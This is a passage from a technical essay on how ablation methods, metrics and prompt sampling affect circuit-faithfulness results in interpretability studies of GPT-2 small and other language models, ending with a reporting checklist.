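In an appendix to the IOI study, knocking out MLP 0 alone made the logit difference negative, so the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. Knocking out all eleven later MLP layers together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, about as low as knocking out MLP 0 alone. At −1.1, the wrong name is about three times as probable as the right one.

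Overwriting the eleven MLP layers lowered the logit difference by 4.66, ten times as much as overwriting nearly 99% of the head outputs. The comparison is uneven because the researchers had chosen which heads to keep but removed all the later MLP layers. Still, it shows that the circuit's heads could not do the task without those layers.

The heads learned to read a residual stream that contains MLP outputs and may need those outputs just to recognise the names, so this result doesn't show that MLP layers choose between them. If the damaged model just couldn't tell the names apart, the logit difference would be near zero. The negative value suggests that the model still copies names but has lost the mechanism that suppresses the repeated one.

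Wang and colleagues also tested whether the circuit was complete by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checking whether the two still performed alike. A greedy search found sets of heads whose removal left their logit differences up to 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the intact model's logit difference. The circuit must be missing something, but this test can't detect a missing MLP layer because every MLP layer runs in both the circuit and the full model.

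The researchers concentrated on attention heads because only attention moves information between positions, which IOI requires. They left the role of MLP layers to future work, so their circuit is not evidence that GPT-2 small performs IOI without MLP layers.

Other studies also keep some components running regardless of their scores. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) built circuits of learned features for sentences that are ambiguous until a later word. In Pythia-70M, the test always kept the embedding and the features of layer 0. One circuit there reached 3.48 times the full model's logit difference, while a circuit in a Gemma model reached only 0.07 times. Adding more features brought faithfulness slowly towards 1, but not steadily, probably because some of them supported the right answer and others opposed it.

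### Six choices behind one score

The IOI test reflects a particular combination of the six choices that Miller and colleagues identify.

| Choice | Options | IOI faithfulness test |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the units | Layers, heads and MLP layers, neurons, learned features | Heads |
| What to cut | A unit's whole output, one connection, or one path from input to output | Whole outputs |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, resampled, noise | Mean |
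| Token positions | All, or only those the circuit specifies | Those the circuit specifies |
| Direction | Corrupted values into a clean run, or clean values into a corrupted run | Into a clean run |
| What to overwrite | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

Miller and colleagues changed several of these choices for the IOI circuit. Resample ablation gave lower faithfulness than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated whole outputs. Faithfulness also fell when they ignored the specified positions and treated each head as in or out of the circuit at every position.

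Cutting individual connections raised the score. The published circuit specifies which heads pass information to which others, but overwriting only the outputs of outside heads leaves every connection between circuit members open, even those it doesn't specify. Cutting those extra connections too, and respecting the specified positions, matches the published hypothesis most closely. The median score was then well over 100%, meaning the isolated circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did. The circuit must therefore omit connections that normally weaken this preference.

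Faithfulness also rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the means. The original test used about seven prompts per template. According to the earlier formula, averaging over seven other prompts increases the expected squared change by one seventh.

Scores on individual prompts varied widely around the average. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. A score that high can arise when the intact model gives the two names nearly equal logits. If the logit difference is 0.01 in the intact model and 2 in the circuit, the ratio is 20,000%. But a few such cases can't explain the wide spread in the middle half, so the circuit often fails to match the model on individual prompts.

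A circuit's score can depend on the ablation method even in a model without MLP layers. One published circuit completes Python docstrings, the comments that describe a function's parameters, in a four-layer attention-only model. Miller and colleagues found that this circuit also scored much better when they replaced the connections outside it with mean values than with resampled ones.

#### The sports circuit

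The largest change came from a circuit that does include MLP layers. The open model Pythia 2.8B can complete "Fact: Phil Simms plays the sport of" with "football". An earlier study had identified components that retrieve the sports of football, baseball and basketball players. Miller and colleagues tested these components by counting how often the correct sport scored highest of the three.

Replacing mean ablation with resampling reduced accuracy to zero. For comparison, mean-ablating the whole model gives roughly 33%, the same as guessing. Resampling the whole model gives 0%, because the donor prompt always names a player of a different sport, and the resampled values push the output towards that sport.

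A circuit can therefore score zero even if it contributes to the right answer. In the earlier example with 200 outside outputs, the circuit added 5 to the right answer's lead, but the right answer still came out behind on every prompt. A score of zero does show that the circuit can't overcome misleading information from the rest of the model.

The researchers who found the circuit wanted to locate where the model recalls the sport, and never meant the circuit to be complete. Miller and colleagues accept that their result doesn't refute the claim about where recall happens. Ablating the circuit itself is a better test of that claim. If recall depends on those components, accuracy should collapse under either replacement.

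### Removing the important parts or keeping only them

Oskin compared the two directions of testing in a model with GPT-2 small's architecture. The 46,080 components were individual MLP neurons and attention-head channels.

| | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions that changed after removing the important components | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Predictions that survived when only those components remained | 33% | 5% | 3% |

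The replacement makes little difference to removal, but when only the important components remain, zeroing preserves eleven times as many predictions as resampling does.

Zero ablation makes a circuit look better than it is because, as Oskin notes, zeroing everything else "also deletes the competition". In this model, the contributions that oppose the predicted token typically total twenty times the net contribution in its favour. Suppose the supporting contributions total 21 and the opposing ones 20, for a net of 1. Zeroing removes most of both and leaves the kept components almost unopposed. Under mean or resample ablation, thousands of components still write to the residual stream, and losing 5% of the supporting contributions is enough to eliminate the net.

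Sometimes the kept components aren't needed for the prediction. On 12% of predictions, the model still gave the same token when every component at that position was zeroed, leaving only the token's own embedding. A circuit test should therefore include a baseline run in which the circuit is ablated too.

After setting those predictions aside, Oskin searched for the smallest set of components that could reproduce each remaining prediction when everything else at that position was zeroed. The median set had eight components, most of them MLP neurons. Eight randomly chosen components never reproduced the token in any of 115 predictions. Earlier positions ran normally, so this doesn't mean the model could run on eight components alone.

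Small sets of components can also be sufficient without zeroing the rest. A variant of the search found sets with a median size of 16 components when the others were zeroed, and 18 when the others were replaced with a background that imitates the usual flow of information between layers. But this variant chose a new set for each background, while the drop from 33% to 3% occurred when the set stayed the same and only the background changed.

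A set that passes the test can produce the answer, but other sets may be able to as well. When Oskin started the search from a random set, it often succeeded too, and a fifth of the resulting pairs of sets had no component in common. With thousands of components to choose from, a search might also succeed because the errors from ablating the others happen to cancel. An experimenter can check for this by restoring random subsets of the ablated components. If the circuit really carries the answer, the model should still produce it after this change.

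#### The same replacement in different models

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, trained small add-on weights so that a model could do a task through fewer connections. When the method closes a connection, the receiving component gets the value from a matched corrupted prompt instead. With these replacement values, the final docstring circuits in the three models below reached accuracies of 0.97 to 1.00. Some docstring circuits from the same study behaved very differently under mean ablation.

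| Model | Connections kept | Share of all connections | Accuracy under mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 5.7% | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 512 | 2.5% | 0.00 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 64 | 1.8% | 0.00 |

The circuit that survived kept the largest share of its model. Senthil Kumar considers this consistent with greater sensitivity when the test ablates more connections, as the linear case also predicts. Three circuits are too few to establish this, especially since the models differ in other ways.

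Circuits from the original models, which had not had this training, were similarly sensitive to the choice of replacement when the test ablated a comparable share of their connections. This suggests that the sensitivity is not just a result of training the models to work with values from corrupted prompts instead of means. The circuits that withstood other replacements generally kept most of the model.

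The choice of replacement value matters less when the test ablates only a small part of the network. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) splits a weight matrix into sparse units and tests which ones a task needs. In one experiment, the ablation affected only the second matrix of MLP 8 in GPT-2 small. The new method still had the smallest circuits on all four tasks after the replacement values were switched from means to zeros, with the ranking of units unchanged. On the greater-than task, it needed 12,303 connections, compared with 184,320 for a competing method. This supports the comparison between methods, though the absolute circuit sizes could still depend on the replacement value.

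#### The two-block test

The pruning test in *Beyond Importance* also keeps a circuit and ablates the rest. Keeping MLP 0 and attention block 9 preserved 78.5% of the logit difference. Keeping the pair that zero ablation ranked highest preserved only 26.4%, no better than keeping a random pair.

This is good evidence that MLP 0 and attention block 9 matter together. But the test replaced the other blocks' outputs with zeros, which made small circuits look better than other replacements did in Oskin's comparison. Repeating the test with means and with values from donor prompts would show whether the two blocks can still determine the output when the other 22 also write to the residual stream.

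### Trained constants for everything outside the circuit

Optimal ablation should help a circuit most, because it trains the replacement values to reduce performance as little as possible. Li and Janson applied it to IOI in GPT-2 small by searching for the connections that best reproduce the full model's output. Their method gives each connection a probability of being kept. During training, it sometimes blends a connection's original value with the replacement, then raises or lowers that probability based on how the loss changes. With optimal ablation, it learns the replacement constants at the same time.

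Circuits with 1,000 connections had a loss 32% lower under optimal ablation than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resample ablation. The search ran separately for each method, so these figures compare the best circuit it found under each one, not the same circuit under all four.

Counterfactual ablation causes more loss than ablation with a trained constant, even though a counterfactual value contains some information about the current prompt and the constant contains none. If missing information were the only source of loss, the constant should do at least as much damage. Li and Janson conclude that part of the counterfactual loss must come from giving the remaining components incorrect information.

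They also compared the published circuits, which were found by hand, with the best ones from their search. Under optimal ablation, the best IOI circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% below that of the published circuit. Under the other methods, circuits with fewer connections than the published one had losses 84% to 85% lower. For greater-than, the losses were 42% lower under optimal ablation and 70% to 84% lower under the other methods. They think the published circuits probably contain the important components, and that the older methods make these circuits look worse than they are.

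That argument is plausible but partly circular, because it uses the quality of the published circuits to judge the ablation method. The constants could also be compensating for weaknesses in a circuit, since training fits them to the particular connections that remain. Fitting constants to random circuits of the same size would test this. If those circuits also came close to the best loss, a low loss would be weak evidence that a circuit contained the right components.

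### How the replacement changes the size of a circuit

The replacement value can determine which connections belong in a circuit. For example, Miller and colleagues examined a compiled model, whose weights exactly implement a known program that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its attention heads reads the token positions directly from the input. Positions are the same on every prompt of a given length, so resampling that connection changes nothing, and the circuit can leave it out. Zeroing the connection removes the positions, so the circuit has to include it.

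An earlier study tested three automatic search methods on this model. It compared their results with the circuit that is correct under zero ablation, which includes the connection, but the methods searched by resampling or an approximation to it, and they appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues adjusted two of the methods to score connections instead of whole components and used the circuit that is correct under resampling for the comparison. All three methods then recovered that circuit perfectly.

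*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* ablates one head or MLP layer of GPT-2 small at a time, working backwards from the last layer. A component stays ablated if the KL divergence from the original model rises by less than a set threshold. At the same threshold, zero ablation also generally produced larger circuits than mean ablation. The researchers attribute this to zeroed activations, which push later components off-distribution.

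On a three-letter acronym completion task, accuracy collapsed once zero ablation removed more than about 20% of the parameters. Mean ablation removed 33% and kept accuracy at 100%, leaving two attention heads and all twelve MLP layers.

This seems to contradict Oskin's result, in which zeroing made small sets look better, but the experiments differ in ways that could reverse the effect. Oskin took means over varied text and ablated neurons and attention channels, while the acronym experiment used means over acronym prompts and ablated whole heads and layers. Means over prompts for a single task preserve everything those prompts have in common, such as the fact that a capital letter should come next, so they supply some of the information the circuit would otherwise have to compute. Means over varied text supply much less of it. So we can't say in general whether zero is the stricter replacement.

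The same study ran the search both with and without the option to ablate MLP layers, which addresses the question the IOI test left open. These results are averages under mean ablation, and the parameter percentages exclude token embeddings.

| Task | Parameters removed, all MLP layers kept | Accuracy | Parameters removed, MLP layers also ablated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acronyms | 32.9% | 99.9% | 63.7% | 78.6% |
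| IOI | 28.7% | 100% | 72.3% | 96.5% |
| Greater-than | 32.7% | 100% | 82.8% | 99.8% |

These percentages give a rough minimum for the number of MLP layers removed. The attention heads together hold a third of the parameters counted here, and each MLP layer holds about 5.6%. Removing 72.3% of the parameters on IOI therefore means replacing at least seven of the twelve MLP layers with their means, even if every attention head is also removed. The same calculation gives about nine layers for greater-than.

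The greater-than result is less impressive than it looks, since a model that always favoured years late in the century would usually be right. A small model trained to imitate GPT-2's outputs reached 93% on this task but only 2% on IOI.

GPT-2 small can still perform IOI when most of its MLP layers are ablated at once, provided that their outputs are replaced with their means over IOI prompts. This is compatible with the collapse that Wang and colleagues saw when they knocked out all eleven MLP layers after the first. They used means over prompts with three different names, which remove more information, and they didn't use a search to choose which MLP layers to keep.

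## Choosing a metric and checking the result

An ablation changes the logits of every token in the vocabulary, and the experimenter has to choose a metric that reduces those changes to one number. That choice can change which MLP outputs look important, even when the rest of the experiment stays the same.

Zhang and Nanda showed this with factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. They corrupted the subject, restored clean MLP outputs for one token and five neighbouring layers at a time, and added up the effects over all layers. The table gives the total at the last subject token divided by the total at the middle subject tokens.

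| Corruption | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Similar subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last subject token matters much more than the middle subject tokens when importance is measured by probability. Under logit difference, its lead is small if the subject is replaced with a similar one and disappears if the subject is corrupted with noise. The claim that MLP layers matter most at the last subject token therefore depends partly on the metric. Li and Janson weakened the same claim by changing the corruption.

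Measuring effects in probability exaggerates the larger of two effects when the right answer starts out unlikely. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 1% in the corrupted run, and restoring one site raises its logit by 3 while restoring another raises it by 1. The probability rises by 16 points for the first site and 1.7 for the second, so the first effect is three times as large in logits but about nine times as large in probability. Logit difference also increases when restoring a site lowers the wrong answer's logit, which may do little for the probability of the right one.

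The choice of metric doesn't always change which components look important. *Weight Patching* (2026) scored attention heads and MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B twice, once by KL divergence and once by how closely an internal vector matched a reference. Heatmaps of the two sets of scores highlighted the same heads and neurons.

### Probability, logit difference and KL divergence

Measuring effects by probability can miss components that hurt the right answer. If the right answer has probability p in the corrupted run, restoring a harmful component can lower it by at most p. Two attention heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit make the right name less likely, and Zhang and Nanda tried to detect them by looking for effects more than two standard deviations from the mean. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the original right name had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run. The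 cutoff was −0.027, so a harmful head had to remove nearly all of that probability to be detected. One of the two heads had an effect of −0.022 and was missed. When the corrupted prompt had three unrelated names, the probability was 0.0005, too low for either head to be detected, but they still detected both using logit difference.

The same floor would hide harmful MLP layers. McGrath and colleagues found that many late MLP layers lower the top answer's logit, so these layers could appear to do nothing in a denoising experiment scored by probability.

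Logit difference has no such floor, and it cancels whatever affects both answers equally. An MLP layer that raises the logit of every name by 2 leaves "Mary" minus "John" unchanged. This is useful for studying how the model chooses between the names, but it hides the layer's role in predicting that a name comes next. Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer logits because components add to them directly. Adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what the other components contribute.

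Accuracy and rank lose still more information. If eleven layers each add 0.3 to a lead of 3.56, removing any one leaves the answer correct, so all eleven score zero on accuracy. If other ablations have already cut the lead to 0.2, removing any one of the eleven flips the answer, making that layer seem decisive. These metrics are better suited to testing whether a finished circuit gets the answer right.

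KL divergence is the better choice when no wrong answer stands out, or when the experimenter wants to know whether the ablated model still behaves like the original. A circuit with half the helpful components and none of the harmful ones can match the full model's logit difference. KL divergence penalises any change in the output, so it is more likely to expose the mismatch. It also registers the layer that raises every name's logit equally. However, it also counts changes unrelated to the task. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, report numerical problems with KL divergence and use a difference in probabilities instead.

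Calculating another metric takes almost no extra compute once the model has run. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend calculating several, and trust logit difference most when the results conflict.

### Lost information or a broken model

A logit difference near zero can mean that the model still predicts names but no longer favors the right one, or that it no longer predicts names at all. These made-up probabilities show how to tell the two cases apart.

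| | "Mary" | "John" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.66 | 0.02 | 3.5 |
| Information about the right name removed | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Model broken | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0 |

In denoising, a patch that breaks the model can look like a partial success. Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. Such a patch could bring the difference to 0 and score (0 + 3)/6, or 50% recovery, without restoring any information. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the logits or log-probabilities of the individual answers. If the patch has restored the answer, the log-probability of the right name should rise.

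#### A flag for scores above 1

*Beyond Importance* scores each block with its own metric, E[(Y − Y′)²] / (2 Var(Y)), where Y and Y′ are again the margins before and after the intervention. It proposes automatically flagging any block that scores above 1 and excluding it from interpretation. This threshold comes from an ideal case in which the components' outputs vary independently and the swap replaces one component's output with a fresh draw from its usual distribution.

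1. Y and Y′ then have the same mean and variance, so E[(Y − Y′)²] = 2 Var(Y) − 2 Cov(Y, Y′).
2. Y and Y′ share every other component and are independent once those are fixed. Their covariance is therefore the variance of the average margin given the other components, which can't be negative.
3. The score equals 1 − Cov(Y, Y′)/Var(Y), so it can't exceed 1.

A score above 1 means the experiment doesn't fit this case. The swap may have created a combination of outputs that the model never produces, there may be too few prompts, or the margin may vary so little that dividing by its variance makes the score unstable.

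The flag fired for 3 of 72 block-task pairs in GPT-2 small across three tasks, all in the first layer. It fired for attention block 0 on IOI, and for attention block 0 and MLP 0 on induction, where the model has to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the prompt. It never fired on factual recall.

In one induction example, the intact model gave the right token, "refining", a probability of 0.81. Replacing MLP 0's output with its output from another induction prompt, the donor, dropped "refining" to rank 3408, and tokens from the donor prompt, such as "Concept" and "Michigan", entered the top five. Swapping attention block 9's output instead left "refining" in first place. Guo, Du and Chen interpret the MLP 0 result as a collapse of the whole output rather than a change of content. The donor tokens suggest that later layers still extracted some information from the inserted vector,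 so misleading content may have caused part of the drop.

Misleading content can trigger the flag even in a normally working model. Suppose the right name leads by about 3.5 on every IOI prompt, with a standard deviation of 1. If a swap makes the model answer the donor's question, the lead becomes −3.5 and the score is 7²/2, or 24.5. The ideal case rules this out because it assumes independent components, but here the components normally all favor the same name.

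The flag can also miss an unnatural replacement. Replacing MLP 0's output with Gaussian noise scored only 0.101 on factual recall, well below the threshold, because the flag measures changes in the margin, not in the internal state. If the margin varies widely between prompts, a replacement that does substantial damage can still score below 1.

The threshold suits swaps better than other ablations. *Beyond Importance* also applies it to zero ablation, although zero isn't a fresh draw from the layer's outputs. A layer that always adds 3 to a margin with a standard deviation of 1 scores 4.5 under zero ablation, even in a linear model. The threshold is too lenient for mean ablation, because a linear layer that varies independently of the rest can't score above 0.5.

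#### Comparing internal states directly

A more direct check compares the model's internal vectors after an intervention with the vectors it normally produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, 2025) made this comparison for three common kinds of intervention, including replacing a vector with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. They measured how far the altered vectors would have to move to match the distribution of natural ones, and used the distance between natural vectors as a baseline. The distance exceeded the baseline for all three interventions.

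They also show that replacing part of a vector can create an unnatural vector. Suppose two neurons' joint values always lie within a circle of radius r centered at the origin. One prompt gives (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). Combining the first value from one with the second from the other gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the center and so outside the circle, although each neuron's value is normal on its own. Replacing the whole MLP output avoids this problem within the layer, but the new output can still combine unusually with the rest of the residual stream. The comparison should therefore use the residual stream after the replacement, or the inputs to later layers.

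An intervention can move activations far from their natural values without doing harm. If the next matrix W maps the unnatural part v of an activation h + v to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh and the matrix's output is unchanged. Grant and colleagues contrast this with changes that activate normally inactive pathways. Such a pathway may produce the behaviour the experimenter expected, and so appear to confirm a false explanation. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, includes a diagnostic for unnatural activations, with the caveat that it "does not eliminate the problem", especially for zero ablation.

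### Variation between prompts

An average score needs an interval, because a different sample of prompts would give a different average. *Beyond Importance* uses a paired bootstrap, which draws 500 prompts at random with replacement from the original 500 and keeps each prompt's clean, swapped and zeroed margins together. It recomputes the scores for each of 1,000 such draws, and the interval spans the middle 95% of the results.

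Keeping the margins together matters when comparing two ablations, because both use the same prompts and the same variance. The earlier question was whether mean ablation harms MLP 0 more than zeroing does. An interval on the difference between the two scores tests this more directly than checking whether their separate intervals overlap.

MLP 0 kept its lead under several changes to the sample. Across three random seeds, its factual recall score stayed within 8% of 0.181 and was three to four times the second-ranked block's. Matching prompts by margin had paired prompts about the same relation somewhat too often. When Guo, Du and Chen reweighted the pairs to correct for this, the score rose to 0.197 and MLP 0 still ranked first.

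These results don't show what would happen with different kinds of prompts. Wu and colleagues scored connections in GPT-2 small on 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts, written from several templates, and extracted a circuit for each prompt. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. Circuits also depended on the template in Pythia-160M and in the IOI and greater-than tasks. The researchers used gradient estimates and didn't report MLP layers separately, but their result is a good reason to distrust an MLP score from a single template.

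Treating all prompts as independent can make an interval far too narrow. If scores vary between templates with variance τ² and within a template with variance ω², the average over T templates with n prompts each has variance

τ²/T + ω²/(Tn)

Adding prompts to each template shrinks only the second term. With 15 templates, 100 prompts each and τ = ω = 1, the standard error is 0.26. Treating the 1,500 prompts as independent gives 0.037, about seven times too small. The bootstrap should therefore resample whole templates, and claims based on a single template should cover only that template.

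Kadu and colleagues follow this principle in their test of how attention heads interact. They summarise the results within each prompt, then within each template, and count how many of the eight templates meet the criterion. They also measure numerical noise by rerunning everything in reverse order with a different batch size. Many effects in their control heads were too small to distinguish from this noise, so they report the comparison with the controls as unresolved. The same precaution applies to MLP layers with scores close to zero.

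### What different patterns suggest

The table assumes that every score uses the same metric and averaging rule, since positive and negative changes can cancel out in an average unless they are squared. "High" means that the ablation is clearly more harmful than ablating a control, such as a random set of the same size.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | Another possibility | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
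| High under zero, low under mean and resample | The layer supplies a constant that the model needs | The source prompts share the content that matters | Take means and donors from prompts without the shared content |
| Low under zero, high under resample | The layer carries prompt-specific content, and a swap inserts misleading content | Another component takes over when the output is zero | Swap in donors that share one property at a time, and zero the layer again with later layers held at their clean outputs |
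| Low alone, high together | The layers are redundant | Each does a small share of the work | Measure the interaction in unsquared logits |
| Low for only one kind of corrupted prompt | The layer does work that both prompts require | The changed information never reaches the layer at the tested token | Change only the suspected shared property, at an earlier token |

MLP 0 in GPT-2 small comes close to the first pattern on IOI, but its swap score may be low only because all the prompts end in "to". Using donor prompts with different last words would test this. If the score stayed low, there would be much stronger evidence that MLP 0 supplies a constant the model needs.

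In the second pattern, training an optimal constant would add little, since it can't do more harm than zero. A low zero score already shows that the model can manage without the layer's information on these prompts, but not whether the intact model uses it. Holding later layers at their clean outputs prevents them from compensating, so if the zero score then rises, that would suggest they act as a backup. For MLP 0 on factual recall, Guo, Du and Chen held the late layers fixed after swapping. This showed how the damage spreads, but not whether later layers hide some of the damage from zeroing.

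If two layers look unimportant alone but matter together, the four-run test from Kadu and colleagues can show whether their effects add up or the layers are redundant. The interaction is near zero in the first case and negative in the second. Denoising each layer alone is a useful second check.

Suppose an MLP layer's importance score under resample ablation is near zero when one athlete replaces another but high when a city replaces the athlete. The layer may be responding to the subject being an athlete, or only to the subject being a person rather than a place. Replacing the athlete with a musician and leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged would test which explanation is right.

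### What to report

Kadu and colleagues end with a checklist for patching studies, and two of its items come from mistakes they could have made in their own comparisons. In one comparison, they patched either one component or two, but only the single patches pushed outputs beyond the donor's values. Joint patching appeared to be the weaker test of some possible interaction in 105 of 185 runs, but in only 9 when both kinds of patching used the same range. In the other, they fitted a model of the interaction to single-component data. Its typical error in predicting the joint result was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for predicting no interaction. They therefore ask researchers to match the ranges of interventions before comparing them, and to test a fitted model on new interventions before relying on it.

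For others to repeat a measurement of MLP importance, a report should state:

1. The model, the layers or neurons, the token positions, and whether the replacement covers the layer's final output or its hidden neurons.
2. The replacement value and how the researchers computed it, including whether they averaged each position separately and how they trained any constant.
3. The source prompts, what they share with the test prompts, and how the researchers matched donors.
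4. How many components they replaced together, which others recomputed, and which they held fixed.
5. The metric as a formula, the intact model's score, and whether they took absolute values or squares before or after averaging.
6. The number of prompts and templates, the unit they resampled for intervals, and the numerical noise if the effects are small.
7. The results of the checks for a broken model, with the replacement vectors or the code to regenerate them, so that others can examine the internal states.
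8. Which of these choices, and which criteria for success, they fixed before seeing the results.
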